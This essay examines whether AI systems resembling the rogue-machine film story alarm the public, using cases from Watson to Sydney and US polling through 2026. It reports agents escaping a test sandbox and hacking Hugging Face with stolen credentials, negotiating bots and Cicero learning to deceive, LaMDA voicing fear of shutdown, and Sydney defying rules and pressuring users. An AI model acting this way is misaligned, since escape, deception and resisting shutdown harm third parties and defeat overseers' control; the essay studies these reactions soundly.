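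The reaction to Watson is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that speech makes a machine alarming. In February 2011 Watson beat two champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* It answered in a calm synthetic voice and won easily, much as HAL wins at chess. Under his last answer Jennings wrote that he, for one, welcomed "our new computer overlords", a joke adapted from *The Simpsons*. Viewers mostly laughed, even though they had watched a talking machine outwit humans and one of the losers had reminded them of the robot uprising.

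### A protein contest and a Go match

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of a large advance that doesn't fit the story. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that other scientists have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

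AlphaFold was one of the biggest advances in the table, but it was not among those that worried people most, so a big advance is not enough to cause alarm.

But the lack of a rogue machine is only one possible reason AlphaFold caused little alarm. Few people outside biology could use it or judge its results, and the expected benefits were medical. It also affected nobody directly. *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people respond to new uses of AI, reviews research on why people reject advice from algorithms. One reason is that they believe algorithms are inflexible and can't take a person's circumstances into account. That objection makes sense for a program that turns down a loan application, but not for one that predicts how an enzyme folds. The result also came out in the first winter of Covid-19, when the pandemic dominated the news.

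AlphaGo is a useful comparison because the same company built it and it was just as narrow a tool. It had no voice, and a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. Giving it a point for seeming to have a mind is generous, and is based on some commentators describing one of its stranger moves as creative.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best professional players in the world, and Lee won one. Experts had expected a machine to need about another decade to reach that level. Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory and a casual experiment.

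The physicist Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained about the "near-apocalyptic hubris" of the news coverage and pointed out that one ranking put Lee fifth in the world, not first. In South Korea people spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, connects the phrase with a huge and unprecedented interest in AI after a machine won in what many considered a sanctuary of human supremacy, though interest in AI doesn't necessarily mean fear of it.

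*Us vs. Them* (2017), based on interviews with 22 people about the match, provides better evidence of fear. The participants talked about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and dreaded that it might come to threaten their existence, even though it could only play Go.

*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) quotes the part of the study that deals with films. When the interviewers asked participants for their impressions of the term "AI", most described watching science fiction. They mentioned Skynet, HAL, Ultron and the machines of *The Matrix*. They also mentioned the robot boy in Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, who wants his adoptive mother to love him.

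The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't prove that the match itself made anyone think of Skynet. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis had argued years earlier that people's shared idea of an artificial intelligence owes perhaps as much to science fiction as to science. If they are right, participants might have named the same films before the match. The study also had a tiny sample and no comparison group of people who had ignored the match. Jordan and colleagues say the participants attended it, but the study's abstract refers only to people who "experienced" it, which could include watching at home.

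Even with these limits, the contrast with AlphaFold suggests that the way people present a narrow tool can make it resemble the rogue machine. AlphaFold also won a contest, but it beat other research groups' programs, and no human champion lost in public. DeepMind and the broadcasters presented AlphaGo's match against Lee as a contest between human and machine. This made AlphaGo look more like the rogue machine because an opponent seems to want something, even if only to win.

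AlphaGo scored zero or one and some people still saw it as a threat to their existence, so a capability doesn't need the features of the story to cause even catastrophic concern. But most of the same people thought of films when they heard the term "AI", so they may have imagined the missing features. The claim that a capability must fit a familiar story to cause public concern is wrong if it is about what the system does. It could still be true if it is about what people imagine, but then it would be little help in predicting which system will alarm them next, because much depends on how somebody presents the system.

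### Two programs that bargained

Facebook's negotiating bots were the opposite of AlphaFold, since they were a small advance that drew a lot of alarm. They came from an ordinary research project to build a program that could bargain in plain English (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017, *Deal or No Deal?*). Two parties had to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each party valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. Each scored up to ten points depending on what it got, but both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

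The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people and trained a program to imitate them. The program wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it scored. They also let it plan ahead by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go after each possible message and choosing the message with the best expected score.

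These changes made the bots tougher but not very impressive. The toughest version averaged 8.0 points to its human partner's 7.1 when they reached a deal, but they reached one in only 57% of conversations, compared with 80% for pairs of people. The bot tended to repeat the same demand in new words, and many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

The famous "secret language" was a side effect of the practice sessions. When the researchers let both copies change as they practised, the messages drifted away from normal English, because the bots earned points for good deals but not for good grammar. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me" and kept repeating "to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might say "the" five times to mean that it wanted five copies of an item. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it kept one copy fixed and mixed in more training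 on human conversations.

Snopes, the fact-checking site, traces how this became a story about dangerous machines. Facebook described the work in a dry blog post on 14 June 2017. A month later the magazine *Fast Co. Design* reported on the odd language without suggesting it was dangerous. The next day, 15 July, Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, and that once they understood this, "people will be extremely afraid, as they should be". He then argued publicly about AI with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

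BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, dates the main wave of alarming versions to between 30 July and 1 August. It lists a headline in which the *International Business Times* asked whether humans had just created Frankenstein. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) includes one headline about engineers who "panic, pull plug" and another about stopping "a Skynet scenario before it begins". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that the *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and that an Australian television channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency".

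Lewis told Snopes that nobody had panicked or shut the project down. He said that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as unplugging an AI, and that if it were, every researcher in the field would be unplugging AIs all the time.

The bots' abilities and script fit stayed the same between June and August, but newspaper headlines described them as having aims of their own and makers who had to stop them in a hurry. The bots as described would score at least three, while the actual bots score one or two. This is the strongest evidence in the table that a familiar story can create alarm, because the same system got a quiet reception until newspapers added the story. Musk's warning is a confound, since it came just before the alarming headlines and may have made editors look for something frightening about AI. There is also no poll showing whether readers were worried or just amused,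 and corrections appeared within days.

Most of these headlines left out the one feature of the story that the bots did have. Lewis and colleagues reported that their bots had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. A bot would show interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then give the item up as if making a sacrifice. A program that learns to bluff by itself is arguably more interesting than one that writes bad English, but it sounds less like a film. The Independent mentioned the deception, though its headline was about the shutdown.

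Five years later Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, announced Cicero, a far better negotiator that Lewis had also worked on. Cicero played *Diplomacy*, a board game without dice in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Players make private deals and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and planned its own moves, and another wrote messages to suit the plan. In 40 online games against people, most of whom didn't know they were playing a machine, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

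Meta tried to make Cicero honest and described it as largely honest, but other researchers later found broken promises and some planned deceptions in its games. In one game, it agreed with Germany to attack England, then assured England of its support. After an outage, another player asked where it had been, and Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

On the generous reading, Cicero gets three points, for using language, deceiving people, and using a method its makers had tried to rule out. It gets none for weapons because its armies were imaginary. Cicero scores higher than the real bots of 2017 and was much more capable. Yet it didn't get much coverage, and most of that was admiring, even though newspapers could have presented it as a machine that had learned to betray humans in a war.

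The setting may explain why Cicero caused so little alarm, because people expect players to lie in *Diplomacy* and don't think they are evil for it. But timing is at least as good an explanation. Meta announced Cicero on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people have probably never heard of Cicero, so it can't have alarmed them. Cicero therefore isn't good evidence against the claim that fitting the story is enough to cause concern. But it does show that a system with some of the story's features can pass almost unnoticed if nobody tells the story about it.

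### Chatbots that wrote about their feelings

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, and argued that it was sentient. It had written that it sometimes got lonely, and Lemoine said it had told him it had a soul. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the transcript went viral immediately, that other experts scoffed, and that Google put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

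When Lemoine asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, it described "a very deep fear of being turned off". The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022) compared this with HAL, which attacks the crew when it is about to be disconnected. The resemblance is real, but LaMDA only produced sentences, and it produced that one in reply to a leading question. Its training data, a vast quantity of human writing, presumably included a good deal of science fiction. LaMDA's strict score is one.

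LaMDA also fitted a gentler story. DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022) mentioned *2001* but used a picture of Johnny 5, the lovable robot in *Short Circuit* who tries to convince people that he is conscious. Lemoine was afraid for LaMDA rather than of it, and he found it a lawyer. People can see a machine that seems to have feelings as a victim or a villain, so the first point on the checklist doesn't always lead to fear.

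Microsoft's Bing chatbot went further in February 2023. Its hidden instructions gave it the codename Sydney and told it to keep the name secret, but users soon got it to reveal it. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, it wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It told a student who had published its instructions that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It gets two points on the strict reading, for speech and for defying its makers. The generous reading adds two more, for the wishes it expressed and for its wish to escape control. It had no power over anyone, and at most it upset people.

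Sydney is the best match in the table, and the journalists who covered it were unnerved. In the middle of the month, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which stopped most of this behaviour. The most film-like chatbot of the period was available for about ten days, mostly to people admitted from a waiting list.

ChatGPT, by contrast, usually replied that it was a language model and had no feelings when users asked about them. It scores one point on either reading, the same as Watson, while LaMDA scores more on the generous one. It was not a great technical leap either, since software developers had been able to use similar OpenAI models for most of the year. Yet people usually mean ChatGPT when they say that chatbots frightened the public.

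### American opinion before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on timing comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
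| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 version described AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do, and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. The later versions used only the term "artificial intelligence (AI)". So the first two rows are not perfectly comparable, but the large change comes afterwards, when the wording was the same.

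The share who were more concerned hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. The image generators, LaMDA, Cicero and ChatGPT all became public in that period, although OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before the second survey began. Lemoine's transcript, in which a machine seemed to fear being turned off, was one of the most widely shared AI stories of the year, but it had no visible effect on this measure six months later.

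Concern then rose by 14 percentage points in under eight months. The rise is far too large to be sampling error, since the 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 points. Most of the increase came from people who would previously have said they felt both ways.

In the three years since then, the figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, while AI systems became much more capable. The share of people who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, but overall concern rose by only one point. Perhaps nearly everyone who was going to be concerned already was. The question also has only three answers, so it can't show whether someone who was a little concerned in 2023 is now very concerned.

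Pew's question measures general concern. Someone who worries that their children will stop learning to write gives the same answer as someone who expects human extinction, so we can't tell from the jump in 2023 whether people had begun to fear a rogue machine. The last survey also ended before the incident with rogue AI agents in July 2026.

### What else changed in 2023

The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 differed from AlphaFold and AlphaGo in many ways besides how well they fit the story. ChatGPT was free to anyone with an internet connection, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. An accountant who had read about AlphaGo had no particular reason to think about her own job, but she could ask ChatGPT to draft a client letter and see how well it did. Watson also talked, but people couldn't use it at home. This difference in access seems to explain the different reactions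 better than anything on the checklist.

The amount of news coverage also changed, as did what experts were willing to say in public. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and an open letter with well-known signatories called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hollywood writers were on strike by then, partly over AI. In July, weeks before Pew's survey, the *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI opened.

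All of this happened between two consecutive Pew surveys, so nobody can tell from the figures how much each part contributed. The effect of the expert warnings is especially hard to isolate. Some of them described machines escaping human control, as in the rogue-machine story, although ChatGPT itself did not fit that story. People who became concerned after hearing Hinton may have responded to the story, his reputation, or his reasons.

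First-hand use can't be the whole explanation either. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half reported using chatbots, substantially more than in the summer of 2024, and roughly a quarter used them every day. Concern stayed level as use grew, whereas it should have kept rising if using a chatbot reliably made people worried. Use may worry some people and reassure others, or it may matter most the first time, when someone discovers what the machine can do.

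Sydney is weak evidence that public concern does not depend on a chatbot resembling the story. Microsoft removed most of Sydney's film-like behaviour in February, and the widely used chatbots that followed were polite and denied having feelings. Yet concern was much higher that summer and has not fallen since. A longer-lasting cause, such as the spread of the technology itself, seems a more natural explanation than the impression left by one bad fortnight, since most Americans never used that version.

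No two real systems differ only in how well they fit the story. AlphaFold and ChatGPT, the pair people most often compare, differ in almost every way.

### Scoring with hindsight

Knowing how people reacted to each system could easily bias these scores. AlphaGo could get a point for its "creative" move, or none because it was only calculating. LaMDA gets one point or three depending on whether a sentence about fear counts as resistance to being switched off. A scorer could make the scores match the reactions almost perfectly by judging the frightening systems generously and the others strictly.

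Applying both readings to every system makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The rule about doubtful cases was also written by someone who already knew the cases. And the two readings sometimes lead to different conclusions, as they do for Cicero. It scores the same as ChatGPT on the strict reading, so its quiet reception is very weak evidence about fit. On the generous reading it scores well above ChatGPT, and looks like a system that should have caused alarm but didn't.

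A better method would be to describe each system neutrally, using only what was known in the first week and omitting its name and the public reaction, and have several people score the description independently. This would prevent much of the later reinterpretation, for example of Cicero, whose deceptions other researchers documented only afterwards. But ChatGPT would be hard to disguise, and scorers who recognised it would remember the reaction.

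The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the scores. Most of these systems are in the table because they became famous, and a system that frightens people is more likely to become famous. Dozens of chatbots may have written about their loneliness to a few hundred users and then disappeared, with the same score as LaMDA but no reaction. A fairer list would start with every system that the large laboratories announced in a given year.

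## What happened to opinion after the "Skynet Day" incident of July 2026

None of the nine systems in that comparison scored above two on the strict reading, so we can't use them to test whether a close match to the rogue-machine story is enough to worry people. The "Skynet Day" incident of July 2026 matched the story far better.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment with no open route to the internet. The agents got out, used stolen credentials and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had approved.

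| Feature of the rogue-machine story | The agents in July 2026 | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| It speaks or seems to have a mind | They wrote messages to one another | 1 | 1 |
| It has aims of its own | They attacked a company, which their makers would have forbidden | 1 | 1 |
| It deceives or defies its makers | They broke the rules of the test | 1 | 1 |
| It escapes or resists being switched off | They got onto the internet | 1 | 1 |
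| It has power over people or weapons | They could break into computers, but controlled no weapons | 0 | 1 |
| There are human victims | A company suffered a break-in, but nobody was hurt | 0 | 1 |

The totals are four and six, compared with two and four for Microsoft's Sydney, the best match until then. Four may still be too many, since escaping and defying were largely the same act. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is closer to cheating on an exam than to what HAL did.

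### How the incident got its name

The Associated Press helped spread the name "Skynet Day", which refers to the Terminator films. In a July article carried by the Washington news station WTOP, it called the term "the new shorthand for July 22, 2026" but did not say who had coined it. The agents had attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, so the date marks the public reaction, not the break-in.

The article also compared the escape to HAL reading the astronauts' lips, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door, and the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift. Only HAL is a machine, but in all three scenes a character turns out to be cleverer than the people around it had assumed. The incident may have matched that part of the rogue-machine story best. The Associated Press told readers that Skynet itself was not at hand.

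Newspapers invented the escape and the panic in their stories about Facebook's bots in 2017. This time the agents really had escaped, so the name "Skynet Day" was much less of an exaggeration. Logan Graham, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, did not need the comparison with a film to be struck by the incident. He told his team to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident".

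Testing whether fitting a familiar story is enough to cause public concern requires an incident that most people had heard of, and we can't tell from the name "Skynet Day" whether they had heard of this one. News coverage was heavy, so many Americans likely knew something about it, but we probably can't infer that most could have described it.

### Opinion before July

In June, weeks before the incident, the American magazine The Argument published a discussion of what might make voters care more about AI. It predicted that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real, and one participant, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that this would take a crisis. Another compared AI with abortion, where polls had not shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened.

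Many people were already worried about AI before the July incident. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 in which 67% of adults were concerned that AI would have uncontrollable consequences. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a survey of 1,004 registered voters at the start of March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults to choose every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned".

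The clearest change in opinion before July was about work. In trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, even though no AI had escaped.

A September poll in which most people said they worried about AI is therefore no evidence that the incident worried them. The evidence has to come from pairs of polls in which similar people answered the same question before and after July, and there are few of these.

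### General concern afterwards

The best before-and-after comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in polls published on 30 March and 30 September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Its March release reported that the share expecting more harm had already been growing. So on this question, opinion worsened before the incident and changed little afterwards, even though the incident resembled a film.

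By contrast, concern in Pew's series rose by 14 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, although ChatGPT scores only one point on the checklist. If fitting the story were enough to cause general concern, the incident should have raised concern by at least as much.

There are two reasons to be careful with Quinnipiac's result. First, the question was about daily life, which a break-in at a company most people had never dealt with doesn't change. Someone could have been badly frightened by the news and still have expected AI to help with their homework or emails. Second, the total can stay level while groups move in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and June 2026, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

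In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since March. If each poll sampled about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the rise could easily be chance. If the samples were as large as the 4,446 people in the August 2025 poll, the rise was probably real, though small. "Highest since March" also normally means that the share was at least as high in March, four months before the break-in.

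Pollsters have often asked whether AI is developing too fast, but the answers from 2026 don't form a trend either:

- In January, 59% of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly and 33% thought the pace was right, as RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.
- In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll thought it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
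- In October, the Los Angeles Times reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

Worry was five points higher in October than in January, but seven points lower than in May. Different pollsters ran the three surveys with different samples and wording, which could explain gaps of this size.

One source, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), does support a recent increase in concern. It is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This need not contradict Quinnipiac, because people who already expected more harm than good in March can come to think the harm is more serious without changing their answer to Quinnipiac's question.

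### Concern about catastrophe

If fitting a familiar story only affects which dangers people worry about, general concern should stay level, roughly as it did here, while fear of catastrophe rises. The questions about human extinction therefore matter more here.

The most widely reported of them came from Public First, a polling company that interviewed 2,064 American adults for the news site *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. Of those interviewed, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.2 points. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

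Landymore's title overstates the result. "Moderate" was the most common answer, and people who call a risk moderate are not usually terrified. The title also says "now", but a single poll cannot show that opinion has changed. Some of the 17% who said they were almost certain that AI will kill everybody may not have meant it literally. People who believed that would probably want to stop AI completely, and CBS News found a few days later that very few Americans did.

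The level of concern seems fairly well established. In ABC News's October poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, close to the 37% who told Public First that destruction was almost certain or a significant risk. But there is no comparable poll from before July for either result.

YouGov has asked a comparable question for longer, about how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November of that year, 43% were (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 the figure had apparently fallen further, to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The ten-point fall is well outside the margin of error and happened while AI was improving quickly, so this kind of concern can change a lot without any obvious event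 to explain it.

The wording adds to the uncertainty because some people will answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still reasonably be very concerned.

In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers with those from 2023 and reported a large rise in worry among liberals but none among conservatives. Pew's surveys show a similar rise in general concern among liberals, but the last one came before the agents escaped.

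| Group | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew), 2023 to June 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov), 2023 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (liberal Democrats in Pew's surveys) | 45% to 63% | 42% to 61% |
| Conservatives (conservative Republicans in Pew's surveys) | Down 14 points | 45% to 44% |

The largest increase in catastrophic concern in any of these polls is among liberals, who became 19 points more concerned about extinction in YouGov's polling. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their minds, this would have raised the overall figure by about five points. The simplest reading is that most of the increase had happened by June, before Skynet Day, because YouGov's polling covers the same three years in which Pew found liberals becoming 18 points more concerned about AI in general, all before July. But the two questions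 measure different things, so it remains possible that liberals spent those three years worrying about jobs and began to worry about extinction only in July.

The conservatives' figures are harder to interpret. YouGov's barely moved, while Pew's dropped by 14 points. Perhaps conservatives had also become less afraid of extinction by June, and the incident raised that fear back to its 2023 level. Comparing 2023 with September 2026 would not reveal such an effect, so testing for it would require a poll from the spring of 2026.

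### What else people heard that summer

Even a clear rise between June and September would be hard to attribute to the incident, because several other AI stories followed it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. By then the OpenAI incident had been the only story of its kind for about eight days. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and both Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

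Public First began its interviews for *Politico* the next day. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) also notes that they took place just as these warnings were making headlines. The break-in was back in the news that week because of reports that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. CBS and YouGov did their interviews a few days later. Reports emerged at the end of the month that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model after it failed to stay reliably within its limits in internal tests. Those reports could have affected only the last of the polls.

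The September polls therefore measure the combined effect of the incident, the other disclosures and the warnings. Of the figures above, only the August Reuters/Ipsos reading falls between the break-in and the September warnings. It was 36%, lower than the September figure, and no monthly reading between April and August was higher than September's. If the incident alone had caused great alarm, the August poll should have shown it. The small rise came in September, after people who build AI systems had told the public to be afraid of them.

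This is weak evidence that the insiders' words mattered more than the incident. Three points may be noise, and the July figure could have been lower than August's, which would mean some of the rise came after the break-in. News can also take time to affect opinion, and METR and OpenAI did not publish their detailed accounts of the attack until 26 August.

In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its September poll as following a series of warnings that week. Worry was already high. In December 2025, YouGov had found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

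Americans seem to have taken the warnings fairly seriously. About half of respondents to the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill everyone meant it, while 26% thought they were advertising their products. But people who already feared AI would be more likely to believe a frightened executive, so the poll doesn't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

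The warnings and the rogue-machine story also overlap as explanations. An executive who describes a machine that its makers can't control is telling that story, with the authority of someone who builds the machines. The July incident gave him a real example. The break-in may have had little effect on opinion in July and much more in September, when Amodei and others explained what it might lead to. Reagan's experience with *WarGames* was similar in one respect, since he acted only after a general told him the danger was real.

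### The break-in without the film

Any rise in concern could be due to the harm itself rather than its resemblance to a familiar story, and no choice of polling dates can rule this out. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers worries anyone whose bank or medical records are kept on a computer, whether or not they have heard of Skynet.

The October answers to ABC News fit this plainer explanation quite well, since more than twice as many people saw a high risk of AI hacking as of human extinction. Hacking is what the agents did. If the incident had mainly reminded people of the film, in which the story goes on to human extinction, we might expect the two figures to be closer. But people might have given the same answers in June, before the incident, because AI companies and the press had already been warning about hacking for months.

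Researchers could use the break-in for an experiment that holds the danger constant. They would give all participants the same account of it but tell half of them that a criminal gang had directed the agents. September polling by Quinnipiac and CBS on misuse and autonomous AI suggests that people might find the version with the gang more frightening.

Much of the growth in public concern about AI in 2026 was also about issues unrelated to a break-in, such as jobs and the environment, including the water that data centres use. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect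 on the environment, up from about half the year before.

These worries may spread to other subjects. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI, and that views didn't closely follow age or party. In the AP-NORC poll, however, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of development than people over 60. The older group includes nearly everyone who was an adult when *The Terminator* opened in 1984, so seeing the film when it was new evidently doesn't make people more worried about pace than having a career ahead of them does.

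### Two parties, one film

The political differences are the best clue to how the incident could affect opinion. Democrats and Republicans presumably know *The Terminator* about equally well, and both could read about the same break-in. If a close match with the story were enough to cause fear of catastrophe, both groups should have become more afraid.

Conservatives were among the voters most worried about a machine takeover in the Fox News poll in March. In that poll, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. By October, ABC News found that only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 40% of Democrats. The gap was smaller but in the same direction in the *Politico* poll, where 60% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 70%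 of those who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk of destruction.

Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and argued that slowing down would help China. Many of his supporters probably adopted his view, as voters often do on subjects they know little about. Harris voters had no such reason to discount the warnings, and some may have taken them more seriously because Trump dismissed them.

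The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because control and extinction are different dangers. A conservative who distrusts large technology companies could easily fear that AI will run people's lives and still find talk of extinction absurd. YouGov's figures also show that fear of extinction has risen among liberals since 2023 but has not fallen among conservatives. Even so, about as many conservatives feared that AI would end humanity two months after Skynet Day as in 2023, when chatbots were new and no AI agent had broken out.

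## Do countries with different stories about robots react differently?

Comparing countries might show how people react to AI when they grew up with different stories, which we can't learn from comparing Democrats and Republicans because they grew up with the same films. If familiar stories cause concern, people who grew up with stories about friendly robots should worry less about machines that rebel than people who grew up with *The Terminator*.

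Japan is the usual example. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) contrasts the robot revolts of Western fiction with Japanese comics, whose most famous hero may be Astro Boy, a robot child Osamu Tezuka began drawing in 1951. A scientist builds Astro Boy to replace his son and then rejects him. Frankenstein's creature takes revenge after being abandoned by its maker, but Astro Boy finds a kinder mentor and fights crime. In another Japanese comic, from 1956, a boy detective directs a crime-fighting robot by remote control, so any danger comes from whoever holds the controls.

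Japanese comics have bad robots too, but Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues point out in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007) that the good side isn't always human. A good robot might fight a human villain or a gang of bad robots.

Religion is a rival explanation for Japan's supposed love of robots. In Shinto, spirits can inhabit objects, so a robot with an inner life may seem less strange to a Shinto believer than to a Christian. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese robotics researchers often gave this explanation in interviews, but that none of them admitted to believing in such spirits.

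Both explanations assume that the Japanese are fonder of robots than Westerners are, and the evidence for that is poor.

### Attitudes to robots in Japan and the West

An early test, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. Most participants were students. The Japanese participants worried more than the others about the effect of robots on society, which the researchers had not expected.

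The 2007 study was larger, with 467 people in seven countries rating 14 statements about robots on a scale from 1 to 5. About half came from universities, and the rest came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In this table, a higher score means a more negative attitude.

| Country | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
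| United States | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Americans, who had grown up with stories like *The Terminator*, were the most positive about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society, but none of the differences between them and the Japanese was large enough to rule out chance. The Japanese were clearly more positive than the Germans on two of the measures, but slightly more negative about robots and emotions.

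Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were concerned about what robots might do to society, perhaps because they saw more of them and knew their faults. The middle column hardly supports this, since the Japanese score is lower than the British, Chinese, German and Mexican ones. Aibo fans were more positive than other people and made up 60% of the Japanese group, which may be why the worry found in 2005 is hard to see here. The groups were small, with only 21 Mexicans, and made up of unusual people, so we can't learn much about whole countries from the study, but it doesn't support the idea that Americans fear robots and the Japanese love them.

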